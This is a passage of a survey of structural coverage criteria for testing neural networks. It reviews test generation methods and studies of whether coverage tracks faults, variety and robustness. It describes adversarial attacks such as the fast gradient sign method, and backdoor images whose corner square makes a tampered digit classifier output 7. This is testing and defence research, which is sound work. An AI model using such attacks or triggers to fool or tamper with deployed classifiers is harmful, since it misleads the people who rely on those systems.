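MC/DC is well established in aviation, but regulators have not simply extended it to neural networks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has examined how far existing guidance, including DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), applies to them. An EASA report on neural networks in safety-critical applications describes a W-shaped development process, which adapts the V-shaped process of ordinary software development to machine learning. Its stages include verification of the requirements, the data, the learning process and the final model used in operation, but none is devoted to structural coverage.

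The code objectives of DO-178C can still apply to the software that runs a network. But a few inputs are enough to satisfy them, so evidence about what the network has learned has to come from these other stages.

EASA has also published a concept paper with guidance for machine learning applications at Level 1, which assist people, and Level 2, which collaborate with them. Binding rules are still in preparation. In response to the European Union's AI Act, EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal sets out a general framework and covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to individual fields of aviation. It was still moving towards these field-specific requirements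 in September 2026, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

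## Generating test inputs to raise coverage

Each uncovered item on a criterion's list can be the target of a new test, such as an input that activates a certain neuron or two inputs that cover a certain neuron pair. According to Guo and colleagues, researchers who generate tests this way assume that a test suite with higher coverage is more likely to expose an error. Checking this assumption requires separating the effect of the criterion from that of the search method, which few experiments do.

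### Judging a test without a label

A generator can produce thousands of images, too many for people to label, so testers need an automatic rule, called an oracle, to decide whether a test passed. Sun and colleagues use their definition of an adversarial example as the oracle. A new image fails if the network labels it differently from a known image within the chosen distance bound. They measure distance by the largest change to any pixel.

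This rule is easy to apply, but it can report false errors and miss real ones. If the bound is large, a changed 4 may look like a 9, and a changed answer is then correct. The rule also compares only the network's two answers, so it reports an error if the network misclassifies the original and classifies the changed copy correctly, but not if it misclassifies both in the same way.

Other tools use different oracles. According to Guo and colleagues, DeepTest, a tool for self-driving software, accepts a steering error on a changed image if it is at most a chosen multiple of the error on the original. DeepXplore, by Pei and colleagues, runs several networks on the same input and looks for disagreement, so it can't reveal a mistake that all the networks share.

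### Solving for an input with linear programming

For small ReLU networks, Sun and colleagues calculate the new input with a linear-programming solver rather than search for it by trial and error. The solver finds the best input that satisfies a list of linear conditions. This works because a ReLU network is linear for any fixed pattern of active neurons.

To cover a pair under SS coverage, in which one condition neuron and one decision neuron must both change sign, the method takes these steps:

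1. Run a known image through the network and record which neurons are active.
2. Keep this pattern for all layers before the condition neuron's layer and for the other neurons in that layer.
3. Reverse the required state of the condition neuron and the decision neuron.
4. Write each neuron's value as a linear equation and each required state as an inequality.
5. Ask the solver for the input that meets all the conditions with the smallest possible change to the original image.

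For the small network, suppose the known input is Q = (0, −1) and the target is the pair A1–B1. On Q, A2 is active and A1, A3 and B1 are not. With A3 off, B1 equals 2(4·x1 + x2) − 7(−2·x2), or 8·x1 + 16·x2, so the solver receives this problem:

```
4·x1 + x2   ≥ 0        A1 becomes active
    −2·x2   ≥ 0        A2 stays active
 −x1 + x2   < 0        A3 stays inactive
8·x1 + 16·x2 ≥ 0       B1 becomes active
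−d ≤ x1 ≤ d            neither coordinate moves
−d ≤ x2 + 1 ≤ d        by more than d
minimise d
```

The solution is (2/3, −1/3), with d = 2/3. This is the same input for which A2 earlier accounted for most of B1's rise. B1's value there is zero, which Sun and colleagues count as active. But B1 also sends zero to the output layer, as it did on Q, so its change of sign cannot have affected the network's answer. With the output layer invented earlier, the network labels both inputs "cat", and the test passes. A solver that minimises distance will always just barely meet at least one of the new conditions, because otherwise it could move closer to the original input.

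Sun and colleagues write that the method is guaranteed to return a pair of inputs if one exists, but this holds only for the activation pattern fixed in step 2. For example, if the known input is R = (0, 1), the same target has no solution. Switching off A1 leaves only A3 active, and B1 then equals A3's output, which is never negative. A failed attempt therefore doesn't prove that a pair can't be covered, and the tester has to try other starting images. In deeper networks the method also fixes all the earlier layers, although SS coverage places no condition on them. This may partly explain why pairs in deeper layers were harder to cover.

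For three of the digit classifiers, each problem had between about 860 and 1,160 variables and took a laptop less than a second to solve. But the largest of the three has 22,852 neuron pairs between its hidden layers, so solving even one problem per pair would take about five hours. The method also doesn't work with activation functions such as the sigmoid, which stay nonlinear even when the set of active neurons is fixed.

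### Gradient search for larger networks

For larger networks, Sun and colleagues replace the solver with a search that follows the gradient, which indicates how the network's output responds to a small change in each pixel. The search alters a copy of a known image with the fast gradient sign method, a standard adversarial attack that shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that most worsens the network's answer. It then checks whether the original and the altered copy cover the target pair.

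If they don't, the search checks how many other neurons in the condition neuron's layer have changed sign. If too many have, the copy has moved too far, and the search moves it back towards the original. Otherwise, the search moves it further away. The search adjusts its step size, and after a set number of steps it stops and tries another image. It isn't guaranteed to succeed, but it worked on VGG16, a network far too large for the solver.

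### The adversarial shares

Sun and colleagues used the solver on ten networks that classify digits, each with an accuracy of at least 97%. They measured coverage and the share of generated input pairs that were adversarial examples. The table gives the range across the networks and the average share, in percent.

| Criterion | Coverage | Adversarial share | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS | 86.7–100 | 5.8–18.9 | 9.8 |
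| VS | 99.1–100 | 5.0–15.8 | 8.3 |
| SV | 98.3–100 | 2.4–6.7 | 4.2 |
| VV | 93.9–100 | 4.5–21.1 | 10.2 |

The gradient search achieved more than 90% SS coverage on a classifier for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and on average 84.36% of the tests it generated were adversarial. On VGG16, the adversarial share was 10.5%, 13.6% or 14.6%, depending on the size of the condition sets. Larger sets also led to larger changes in the image.

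The adversarial examples from the digit experiments are weak evidence that the criteria are useful, although Sun and colleagues treat them as support and call the results promising. VV coverage has the highest average share of adversarial examples, yet its requirement in these experiments didn't depend on which condition neuron was in the pair. So VV targets produced about as many adversarial examples as SS targets did, without testing any particular neuron's influence.

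The adversarial share also seems to depend heavily on the network. One classifier, with hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons, had the highest share under all four criteria. Sun and colleagues use the share, together with coverage, to compare networks, and regard a network with high coverage and a low adversarial share as robust. In one comparison, a convolutional network with 14,208 hidden neurons had a share of about 1.6%, while one with 1,536 had about 7%. Coverage was at least 99.7% for both, so the comparison depended on the adversarial share. The fast gradient sign method, which uses no coverage criterion, gave the same ranking.

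The further an image moves from the original, the less certain it is that the old label still applies. Sun and colleagues generated another set of tests for VGG16 that had to push neurons above their training range, and 22.7% of these were adversarial. But the largest pixel change averaged 3.49, whereas in one of their SS examples a change of at most 0.26 switched the classification from "traffic light" to "lipstick".

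They also suggest that a network is more robust if most of its adversarial examples lie close to the originals. The opposite should be true, since a small distance means that the network is easy to fool.

### Concolic testing

Concolic testing of ordinary software alternates between running a program on actual inputs (concrete execution) and solving for an input that takes a new path (symbolic analysis). *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* adapts this method in a tool called DeepConcolic, which runs the existing tests and picks the test that appears closest to meeting an unmet requirement, along with that requirement. For neuron coverage, it picks the test and inactive neuron for which the neuron's value is closest to becoming positive, after adjusting for the different scales of the layers. For SS coverage, it picks the test and condition neuron for which the neuron's value is closest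 to zero.

The tool then uses linear programming or another optimisation method to solve for a new input, which it adds to the suite if the input is close enough to an image with a known label. If the tool reaches the computing limit for a requirement, it records a failure and moves on. Unlike DeepXplore, the tool doesn't steer directly towards wrong answers, because the oracle checks for adversarial examples only after generation has finished.

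Starting from a single image, DeepConcolic reached 97.6% neuron coverage on MNIST when it limited the largest pixel change, compared with 81% to 83% for DeepXplore. On CIFAR-10 it reached 85% with that limit and 98.6% when it limited the number of changed pixels, while DeepXplore reached 78% to 83%. But DeepXplore finished in seconds, while DeepConcolic had a time limit of 12 hours.

The adversarial shares, given as percentages in this table, varied widely. "Size" means the tool limited the largest pixel change to 0.3, and "count" means it limited the number of changed pixels to 100.

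| Criterion | MNIST, size | CIFAR-10, size | MNIST, count | CIFAR-10, count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 5.59 |
| SS coverage | 0.02 | 0.36 | not run | not run |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.20 | 7.71 | 0.09 | 4.13 |

On MNIST, a different distance measure cut the share for neuron coverage from 13.93% to 0.53%. With the size limit, the share for neuron coverage was almost 700 times that for SS coverage, even though SS coverage subsumes neuron coverage. This comparison puts SS coverage at a disadvantage, because the neuron coverage runs started from one image and the others from 1,000, and the SS runs targeted only some of the neurons. Still, the share for SS coverage on digits was 0.02% here and at least 5.8% in Sun and colleagues' experiments, although both used linear programming. The share can differ by a factor of several hundred between two set-ups,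 so it is a poor measure of the criterion.

### What would show that the criterion helped

All these methods make small changes to known images, and neural networks can make mistakes on images changed in this way. The gradient search also starts with an adversarial attack. The methods would therefore find some adversarial examples whatever the coverage target was, and a high share of adversarial examples may reflect a fragile network, a generous distance bound or an effective search.

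A proper control would keep the starting images, search method, distance bound and computing time the same and change only the target. For the linear-programming method, one set of runs could target uncovered SS pairs and another randomly chosen sign changes, whether or not an earlier test had covered them. If the SS runs exposed more errors, or different kinds of errors, with changes of the same size, that would suggest that the criterion contributed. Sun and colleagues report no such comparison. They cite earlier work that found random generation extremely inefficient, but outperforming random generation would show only that a directed search works.

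*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* compares concolic search with a random baseline at finding pairs of nearby inputs for which the network's output changes much more than the input does. This target is not a structural criterion. For one digit image, a million random pairs reached a ratio of output change to input change of at most 3.23, while the concolic search reached 10.38. Directed search can therefore find behaviour that random sampling misses, but the experiment didn't count errors.

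Many gradient-based generators make the effect of coverage even harder to isolate because they search for errors and increase coverage at once. DeepXplore changes an image both to make one network disagree with the others and to activate neurons that no test has activated. Researchers can tell whether the coverage objective helps find errors only by also running DeepXplore without that objective.

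The survey by Guo and colleagues lists 36 studies that evaluate a test generator by the number or proportion of error-revealing inputs, but only eight that examine the effect of coverage guidance. The eight include DeepXplore, DeepHunter (a tool for image networks), and tools for program code and for networks that learn by trial and error.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing is a way of testing software with large numbers of randomly altered inputs. Coverage-guided fuzzing keeps an altered input if it raises coverage and uses it as a starting point for further changes. Yuan and colleagues used the following loop for image networks:

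```
pool = 1,000 test images
repeat for 10,000 rounds or six hours:
    pick an image from the pool
    up to 50 times:
        alter it at random
        if the alteration is small enough and coverage rises:
            add the new image to the pool
            go to the next round
```

The alterations include changes in brightness, contrast and texture, as well as shifts, rotations and blurring. An alteration is small enough if it affects less than 20% of the pixels or changes no pixel by more than 40% of the full scale. The label should stay the same, so a different answer counts as an error.

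Coverage has a weaker role here than in the linear-programming method because it determines only which altered images to keep, not how to alter them. The pool therefore stops growing once a criterion reaches its maximum, while a criterion that counts almost every image as new gives little guidance because nearly all images are kept.

Tools differ in how they choose which images to alter and which to keep. According to Guo and colleagues, DeepHunter favours images that it has altered less often. TensorFuzz keeps an image if its neuron outputs are far enough from those of the nearest earlier image, so it doesn't need a list of items to cover. Some tools use coverage to choose the alterations. For example, DeepSmartFuzzer treats alterations as moves in a game and explores the sequences that have raised coverage most. Others use generative models to produce realistic variants and keep those that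 add coverage.

### Guided and random mutation compared

Yuan and colleagues ran their loop with different criteria, including their own NLC, on two ResNet networks and compared the results with those from random mutation. The table shows how many images each run kept and how many of those the network got wrong.

| Guidance | CIFAR-10, kept | CIFAR-10, wrong | ImageNet, kept | ImageNet, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
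| None (random) | 10,000 | 4,730 | 10,000 | 6,448 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,817 | 1,063 | 4,157 | 3,309 |
| K-multisection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron boundary | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 1,458 | 844 | 3,967 | 3,127 |
| Top-k patterns | 9,380 | 5,983 | 10,000 | 7,190 |
| NLC | 10,000 | 8,716 | 10,000 | 9,975 |

Guidance by neuron coverage found fewer errors than random mutation did, and fewer than a quarter as many on CIFAR-10. A larger share of the images it kept were errors (59% compared with 47%), which could matter if people have to inspect each one. NLC did better than random mutation on both measures and on both datasets. Top-k patterns did too, by a smaller margin, although almost any new image raises coverage under that criterion.

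The comparison does not isolate the effect of coverage guidance. The random run skipped the check on the size of the alteration as well as the check on coverage. It also kept the first altered image in every round, whereas a guided run could try up to 50, so the NLC run may have examined many more candidates. A better baseline would apply the same size check and accept images at random, at the same rate as the guided run.

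Skipping the size check probably helped random mutation find errors, since heavily distorted images are easier to misclassify, so the missing check is unlikely to explain NLC's lead. NLC's images were also closer to real photographs by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower for more natural ones. On ImageNet, the distance was 99 for NLC and 132 for random mutation. It was 368 for the few images kept under neuron boundary coverage, many of which were hard to recognise. Harel-Canada and colleagues had already found that generating tests to raise neuron coverage made the inputs less natural.

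The size check in the published algorithm compares a new image with the one it was made from, which may already have been altered. Small alterations can therefore add up over many rounds until the original label no longer applies, but the oracle would still count a changed answer as an error.

The zeros for k-multisection coverage are also puzzling, because they mean that none of the altered images in the fuzzing run reached a new section. In another experiment by Yuan and colleagues, noisy copies of only 100 test images raised this measure by 27 percentage points on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, with the same number of sections. The zeros may be due more to how the fuzzing loop was set up than to the criterion.

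Guided searches produced more varied errors. On ImageNet, random mutation found almost twice as many errors as neuron coverage, but they fell under 595 different wrong labels, compared with 672 for neuron coverage and 732 for NLC. On CIFAR-10, random mutation and neuron coverage both produced errors under all ten labels, but the errors found with neuron coverage were spread more evenly. A tester who wants to find different kinds of mistakes may undervalue a guided search by looking only at the total number of errors.

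## Whether coverage tracks faults, variety and robustness in image networks

A coverage figure is useful if it rises and falls with something a tester wants to know, such as how varied the test inputs are, how many faults they expose or how robust the network is. Researchers usually check this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if higher coverage always goes with a higher value of the other quantity, −1 if it always goes with a lower value, and close to 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

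Differences in test suite size can produce a high correlation between coverage and the number of errors found. If a network gets 5% of images wrong, a random suite of 100 images contains about 5 errors and a suite of 1,000 about 50. The larger suite will usually have higher coverage too, so coverage and errors would correlate strongly even if coverage were useless for choosing between two suites of the same size. The better experiments therefore keep the size fixed.

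Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2023 and used networks that are small by current standards. They mainly tested output-range criteria.

### Variety of the inputs

The first claims about variety concerned neuron coverage. Pei and colleagues reported that DeepXplore generated more varied inputs when it was also optimized to raise neuron coverage. *DeepTest* (2017) found that the neuron coverage of a road image correlates with the steering angle the network outputs, and concluded that coverage approximates the variety of inputs and outputs well. But this correlation only shows that some scenes activate more neurons than others. A suite could have high coverage because it contains many scenes of one kind that activates many neurons.

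Sun and colleagues compared neuron coverage with SS coverage on subsets of MNIST. Images of a single digit gave more than 90% neuron coverage, so adding the other nine digits could hardly raise it. SS coverage rose steadily as they added digits. Neuron coverage at a low threshold is therefore a poor measure of variety.

Usman and colleagues ran a similar experiment with suites of equal size, using their tool DNNCov. They drew six suites of 800 MNIST images each, containing one, two, three, five, seven or all ten digits. They measured each suite's coverage under 14 versions of the criteria, including output-range criteria, top-k coverage and the four MC/DC-style criteria. The suite with all ten digits had the highest coverage under 11 of the 14. Neuron coverage at threshold zero was 100% for every suite, and SS and SV coverage were 0% for every suite.

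Usman and colleagues measured zero SS coverage, whereas Sun and colleagues found a steady rise. The results probably differ because Usman and colleagues applied the MC/DC-style criteria to feature maps instead of single neurons. A feature map is a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions in an image. The original definition requires two images to switch every neuron in one such set and none in the others, which ordinary images will rarely do.

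With the full standard test sets, SS coverage was above zero on all five networks measured, but it varied widely, as the percentages in the table show.

| Network | SS | SV | VS | VV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 5.8 | 63.5 | 23.1 | 100 |
| LeNet-4 | 44.2 | 35.7 | 58.2 | 67.2 |
| LeNet-5 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 13.7 | 15.2 |
| ResNet20 | 24.7 | 51.6 | 52.2 | 99.6 |
| TinyTaxiNet | 27.6 | 28.7 | 41.7 | 46.9 |

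LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 are closely related digit classifiers, but the same 10,000 images produced four times as much SS coverage in one as in the other.

The experiment with 800 images is reasonable evidence that most criteria rise with the number of digits. Accuracy didn't rise with the number of digits and stayed between 95.9% and 97.5% on all six suites. But Usman and colleagues rescaled the changes in each criterion before plotting them, so their summary shows the direction of each change but not its size. A tester with labelled images can also count the digits without measuring coverage. Coverage would be more valuable if it detected variety that the labels leave out, such as handwriting styles, but this experiment didn't test that.

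Yuan and colleagues also compared equal-sized suites, in tests of BigGAN, a network that generates images from random numbers and a class label. They started with 32,000 inputs spread evenly over the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and reduced them by keeping either some inputs from every class or all inputs from some classes.

| Criterion | 16,000 inputs, ten classes | 16,000 inputs, five classes | 3,200 inputs, ten classes | 3,200 inputs, one class |
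|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 (%) | 84.9 | 82.9 | 79.7 | 76.9 |
| Top-1 neuron coverage (%) | 27.8 | 27.2 | 17.0 | 15.6 |
| NLC | 776 | 281 | 654 | 179 |

Neuron coverage and top-1 coverage fell slightly when classes were missing, but fell more when the suite shrank from 16,000 inputs to 3,200. NLC, the layer-wise measure that Yuan and colleagues proposed, instead fell by 64% when half the classes were missing and by only 16% when the suite shrank to 3,200 inputs. For this network, NLC therefore measured the variety of classes much better than the older criteria did.

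### Faults in suites of equal size

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, challenged the early evidence that coverage correlates with faults. They compared test sets of the same size but different error rates and found no strong correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified natural images. They also found that adversarial examples occur throughout the space that the criteria divide into small regions, while natural images occupy very little of it.

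If adversarial examples are everywhere in that space, a search for them will succeed in regions that tests have already covered as well as in new ones. Li and colleagues concluded that the apparent ability of high-coverage suites to find faults probably came from the adversarial search, not the coverage. Their paper was short and its experiments were preliminary, but it identified the control missing from *DeepGauge*.

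Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, ran a much larger experiment on neuron coverage alone. They tested eight networks: four that read digits, two that classify CIFAR-10 photographs and two that steer a car. They built each test suite by taking 100 images, with equal numbers from every class, and altering them with one of two adversarial attacks.

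To produce suites with different coverage, they added a second goal to the attacks, which was to spread each layer's activity more evenly over its neurons. This switches on neurons that would otherwise stay inactive. By varying the weight of this goal, the targeted layer and the attack settings, they created 2,095 suites. They then correlated neuron coverage with three properties of the suites:

| Property of the suite | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
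|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that succeed | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Evenness of the predicted labels | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

A correlation counts as strong here if it is at least 0.7. The 64 results for attack success come from eight networks, two attacks and four activation thresholds. Both strong positive correlations (0.76 and 0.75) come from one digit network under one attack. A smaller network of the same type had correlations of −0.23 and −0.18 under the same attack and thresholds.

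The evenness result arises because images of some classes already activate more neurons than others. An attack that tries to raise neuron coverage therefore pushes the network's predictions towards those classes.

The negative correlations with attack success are harder to interpret, because the attacks optimized for both errors and coverage. On average, 65% of attacks succeeded with no weight on coverage, 53% with a weight of 1 and 35% with the highest weight. The search for coverage may have interfered with the search for errors, so the correlations don't show that an existing suite with high coverage is worse than one with low coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues draw a similarly limited conclusion. They warn researchers against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, but don't call it useless.

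### Counting faults instead of errors

A network's errors often resemble each other. If it mistakes twenty slanted 4s for 9s, the errors probably have one cause, and a test suite that exposes all twenty is no better than one that exposes a few. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) therefore estimates the number of separate faults. It describes each misclassified image by its features from a VGG16 network, its correct label and the wrong label it received. It then clusters similar errors and counts each cluster as one fault. The six combinations of network and dataset had between 85 and 187 faults each.

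To check the groups, the researchers retrained two networks on the original data plus 85% of the images from one group. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy on images they had previously misclassified, averaged over the ten largest groups.

| Network | Rest of the same group | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer convolutional network | 67% | 28% |
| ResNet20 | 69% | 30% |

Retraining on a group helped that group far more than the others, but the others also improved, so the groups seem to reflect partly separate causes.

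The researchers then drew 60 random suites at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 natural images, and correlated coverage with the number of faults. They tested output-range criteria, top-k coverage and two versions of surprise coverage. They compared these with geometric diversity, which measures how widely the features of a suite's images are spread and needs no access to the tested network. These are the results for three LeNet networks and the 12-layer network, with 20 correlations for each measure:

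| Measure | Range of correlations | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | −0.22 to 0.29 | 2 of 20 |
| K-multisection coverage | −0.13 to 0.36 | 2 of 20 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | −0.30 to 0.32 | 3 of 20 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 0.00 to 0.36 | 4 of 20 |
| Geometric diversity | 0.25 to 0.39 | almost all |

With 80 correlations for the four coverage criteria, about four would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance. The table has 11 significant correlations, one of them negative. There may be a weak relation for some networks and suite sizes, but it's too unreliable for a tester to depend on.

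Geometric diversity had a consistent but modest relation with faults. It had an advantage because the diversity measure and the groups of errors both rely on VGG16 features. The researchers suspected that varied suites might simply contain more groups of every kind, whether or not the network made errors. To check, they grouped all the test images and found no significant positive correlation between the number of groups in a suite and the number of faults it exposed. This makes a purely mechanical explanation less likely, but the diversity measure and the error groups still rely on the same features.

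The result also depended on how failures were measured. In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the share of misclassified images. Diversity showed an advantage only when similar errors were counted as one fault. This is a sensible way to count, but a different clustering could produce different faults.

### Adversarial and backdoor images as faults

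Usman and colleagues also kept suite size fixed when they tested for defects. They started with 1,000 clean MNIST images and replaced up to 10% of them with adversarial examples. Coverage rose under 10 of the 14 versions of the criteria, all except VV coverage and three of the four versions of neuron coverage. SS coverage rose from zero on the clean images to slightly above zero.

A second experiment used backdoor images, each with a small white square in one corner that triggered the tampered network to classify it as a 7. Coverage rose under only five versions of the criteria: both versions of k-multisection coverage, one of the two versions of top-k coverage, and the two boundary criteria. It did not rise under any version of neuron coverage or the MC/DC-style criteria, and it fell under four versions of the criteria.

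Coverage on the boundary criteria rose because the square pushes some neurons beyond their training range. On the clean suite, no corner-case region contained more than one image. After the replacement, one region contained about 65 of the 100 backdoor images on average. A tester who examined that region's neuron might well discover the trigger. The overall coverage figure would be less informative, because any other unusual mark that affects the same neuron could also raise the percentage.

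VV coverage was 100% on both the clean and the adversarial suites. Usman and colleagues also counted the pairs of inputs that covered each requirement, and the average rose from about 35,200 to 44,300 when they added adversarial examples. They take this as a sign that the adversarial suite is better and may reveal more defects. The count does add information when coverage is already 100%, but the adversarial images came from the strongest of five attack settings. A fair test would also need equally distorted images that the network still classifies correctly.

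In a control of this kind, Yuan and colleagues changed 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with adversarial attacks but kept the changes small enough that the network's answers stayed the same. On ResNet, images changed by the Carlini-Wagner attack raised boundary coverage by 3.3 percentage points over the training data, while the full set of 10,000 unchanged test images added nothing. Distortion can therefore raise boundary coverage without causing new errors. The effect depends on the attack, since images changed by projected gradient descent didn't raise boundary coverage.

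### The dispute over assumed rankings

Nobody knows the correct coverage of a test suite, so Yuan and colleagues evaluated criteria by whether each criterion ranked several suites in the expected order. To test for variety, they used three suites of photographs. The first was the standard test set. The second had as many images as the first, and the third had ten times as many, but both contained only noisy copies of the same 100 test images. They assumed that the standard set should have the highest coverage and the smaller set of copies the lowest.

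The table shows how much each suite added to the coverage of the training data for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. All figures except those for NLC are percentage points.

| Criterion | 10,000 test images | 10,000 noisy copies | 100,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| K-multisection, k = 100 | 8.5 | 27.0 | 28.4 |
| Neuron boundary | 0 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

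NLC produced the assumed order for this network and for the five other image classifiers. The older criteria mostly gave the largest suite the highest score, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that these criteria measure the number of inputs rather than their variety. But the number of inputs explains little of the increase in k-multisection coverage. Replacing the test images with the same number of noisy copies added more than 18 points, while using ten times as many copies added only 1.4. The noise seems to have moved neuron outputs into sections that ordinary images don't reach.

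To test whether coverage tracks faults, Yuan and colleagues assumed that adversarial examples should have higher coverage than the standard test set. NLC and the boundary criteria met this expectation, but neuron coverage and top-k coverage did not. The adversarial examples first came from the 50,000 training images, while the standard set had only 10,000 images. When they made adversarial examples from the test images instead, NLC on ResNet was still 8.6 for those examples and 1.0 for the ordinary images, so suite size can't explain that result.

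They used the same method with the 1,000 distorted images that had kept their labels. They assumed that this suite should have lower coverage than the full test set, because it was a tenth of the size and exposed no errors. NLC gave it lower coverage on all three networks and for both attacks. The boundary criteria did not do so for images from the Carlini-Wagner attack.

Kim and colleagues reject these rankings as a way to judge criteria, arguing that coverage differs from the ability to expose faults. In ordinary software, a single test that triggers a bug may run very little of the program, while a large suite can run nearly all of it without finding the bug. Similarly, a suite of only adversarial examples might expose many errors but leave ordinary cases untested, so it need not have higher coverage.

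Kim and colleagues also dispute that the distorted images with unchanged labels make a weak suite. Such images lie closer to the point where the network would change its answer, so they may reveal errors after developers modify the network. To test this, Kim and colleagues created 101 mutants, copies of a CIFAR-10 network to which they added the kinds of mistakes developers make. The original test images exposed 44 of the mutants, and the distorted images exposed 46.

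A difference of two mutants on one dataset shows that the assumed order can be wrong, but it is too small to show that the distorted images are generally better. Kim and colleagues present it only as a counterexample. Their main point holds even if the two suites are equally good, because a criterion shouldn't be judged worse for giving similar scores to suites that find similar numbers of faults.

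Their counterexamples on variety are less convincing. They compared the distribution of neuron outputs for the full test set with the distribution for noisy copies of 100 images, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

| How they chose the 100 images | Difference from the full test set |
|---|---|
| One from each of 100 clusters of similar images | 0.00008 |
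| At random | 0.00006 |
| All from one cluster | 0.0114 |

By this measure, noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images have almost the same variety as 10,000 different photographs. By another measure, which divides the test set into 40 clusters, 40 well-chosen images can represent the whole set. These results confirm that variety depends on the measure. But a measure that barely distinguishes 100 photographs from 10,000 may be too coarse, and most testers would expect the larger collection to contain situations that the smaller one lacks.

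Some evidence for NLC doesn't depend on the disputed rankings. The BigGAN comparison includes pairs of suites with the same number of inputs but different numbers of classes, which can be ranked without deciding whether size or variety matters more. Kim and colleagues also accept the design of the fuzzing experiment, in which fuzzing guided by NLC found more errors than random mutation, although the random baseline had its own problems.

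For future evaluations, Kim and colleagues recommend a series of suites in which each contains the previous one plus new tests, so that there is no dispute about which suite is stronger. A correlation would mean little in such a series, as with the growing suites of Dola and colleagues, so Kim and colleagues suggest measuring how much the added tests change each criterion's coverage. They would also prefer to use developers' real mistakes, but the field has no comprehensive collection of these, so mutants are the best available substitute.

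### Robustness and retraining

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, examined the quality of the network instead of the test suite. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and attacked each with three methods. They then retrained each network three times, once with each method's adversarial examples added to the training data. They measured output-range criteria, top-k criteria and surprise measures on all 100 networks, original and retrained. Training, attacks and measurements took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

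The study measured robustness with the CLEVER score and the Lipschitz constant. The CLEVER score estimates how far an input must change before the network's label changes, so a higher score means a more robust network. The Lipschitz constant limits how much the network's output can change for a given change in the input.

Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. On MNIST, no other criterion correlated significantly with either robustness measure. On CIFAR-10, k-multisection coverage, top-k coverage and one surprise measure also had negative correlations with the CLEVER score. Strong neuron activation coverage had the only positive correlation, which was weak.

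Dong and colleagues ran the same standard test images through every network trained on a dataset, so their correlations show whether networks with higher coverage on those images are more robust. They do not compare test suites, whereas a tester usually has one network and several possible suites. Coverage also varies between networks for reasons that have little to do with robustness, such as the number of neurons and the typical size of their outputs.

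In a second analysis, more relevant to testers, Dong and colleagues measured how much each set of adversarial examples raised coverage and how much more robust the network became after retraining on them. They found no correlation between the two for any criterion, except a negative one between top-k coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10. Their explanation is that retraining, unlike fixing a bug, can produce what is effectively a new network.

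They also warn that the results depend on the type of network. Some correlations in the GoogLeNet family, whose layers are unusually wide, had the opposite sign to those in the LeNet and VGG families. A correlation calculated over all the networks can therefore hide differences between the families.

*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared adversarial examples from a coverage-guided method with those from gradient-based attacks. The coverage-guided method was worse at finding defects and at making networks more robust through retraining. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the study and extended it to four datasets. It too found that examples chosen to improve coverage were no better for retraining.

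A gradient-based attack is designed only to cause errors, so it is a hard baseline to beat. Coverage-guided search could still find different errors, even though it did worse in this comparison. But this evidence gives developers who want robustness against adversarial examples no reason to choose their retraining data by neuron coverage.

Guo and colleagues report that researchers have also looked for a link between coverage and fairness but found only weak correlations. Fairness here means that a network treats different groups alike and similar individuals alike.

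### How supporters of coverage can respond

Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that code coverage has faced the same criticism. Experiments on ordinary software also found no clear correlation between code coverage and defect detection, yet developers still use it widely. Supporters could argue that a weak correlation is therefore no reason to abandon neuron coverage, but the comparison is imperfect because an uncovered neuron is much harder to act on than an uncovered line of code.

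Yan et al. (2020) found that structural and non-structural criteria complement each other and identified practical uses for the existing measures. Usman and colleagues recommend choosing suites that score highly on several criteria. This could help with specific weaknesses, since boundary coverage rose with the backdoor images and neuron coverage did not. They still conclude that many existing structural criteria measure neither functional variety nor a suite's ability to detect defects.

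Kim and colleagues object that most evaluations rely on adversarial examples and neglect other faults, such as errors in the code that defines the network or badly chosen training settings. This also partly defends older criteria, since a criterion that does poorly with adversarial examples might do better with these faults. But the studies of natural images weaken this defence, because there too they found no reliable relation between misclassifications and neuron coverage or the criteria closest to it.

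### Which criteria nobody has tested independently

The negative results apply only to the criteria that researchers measured. The table lists these criteria for the main studies. Top-k criteria and NLC are the only combination criteria among them.

| Study | Criteria tested | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Harel-Canada and colleagues | Neuron coverage | 2,095 suites, 8 networks |
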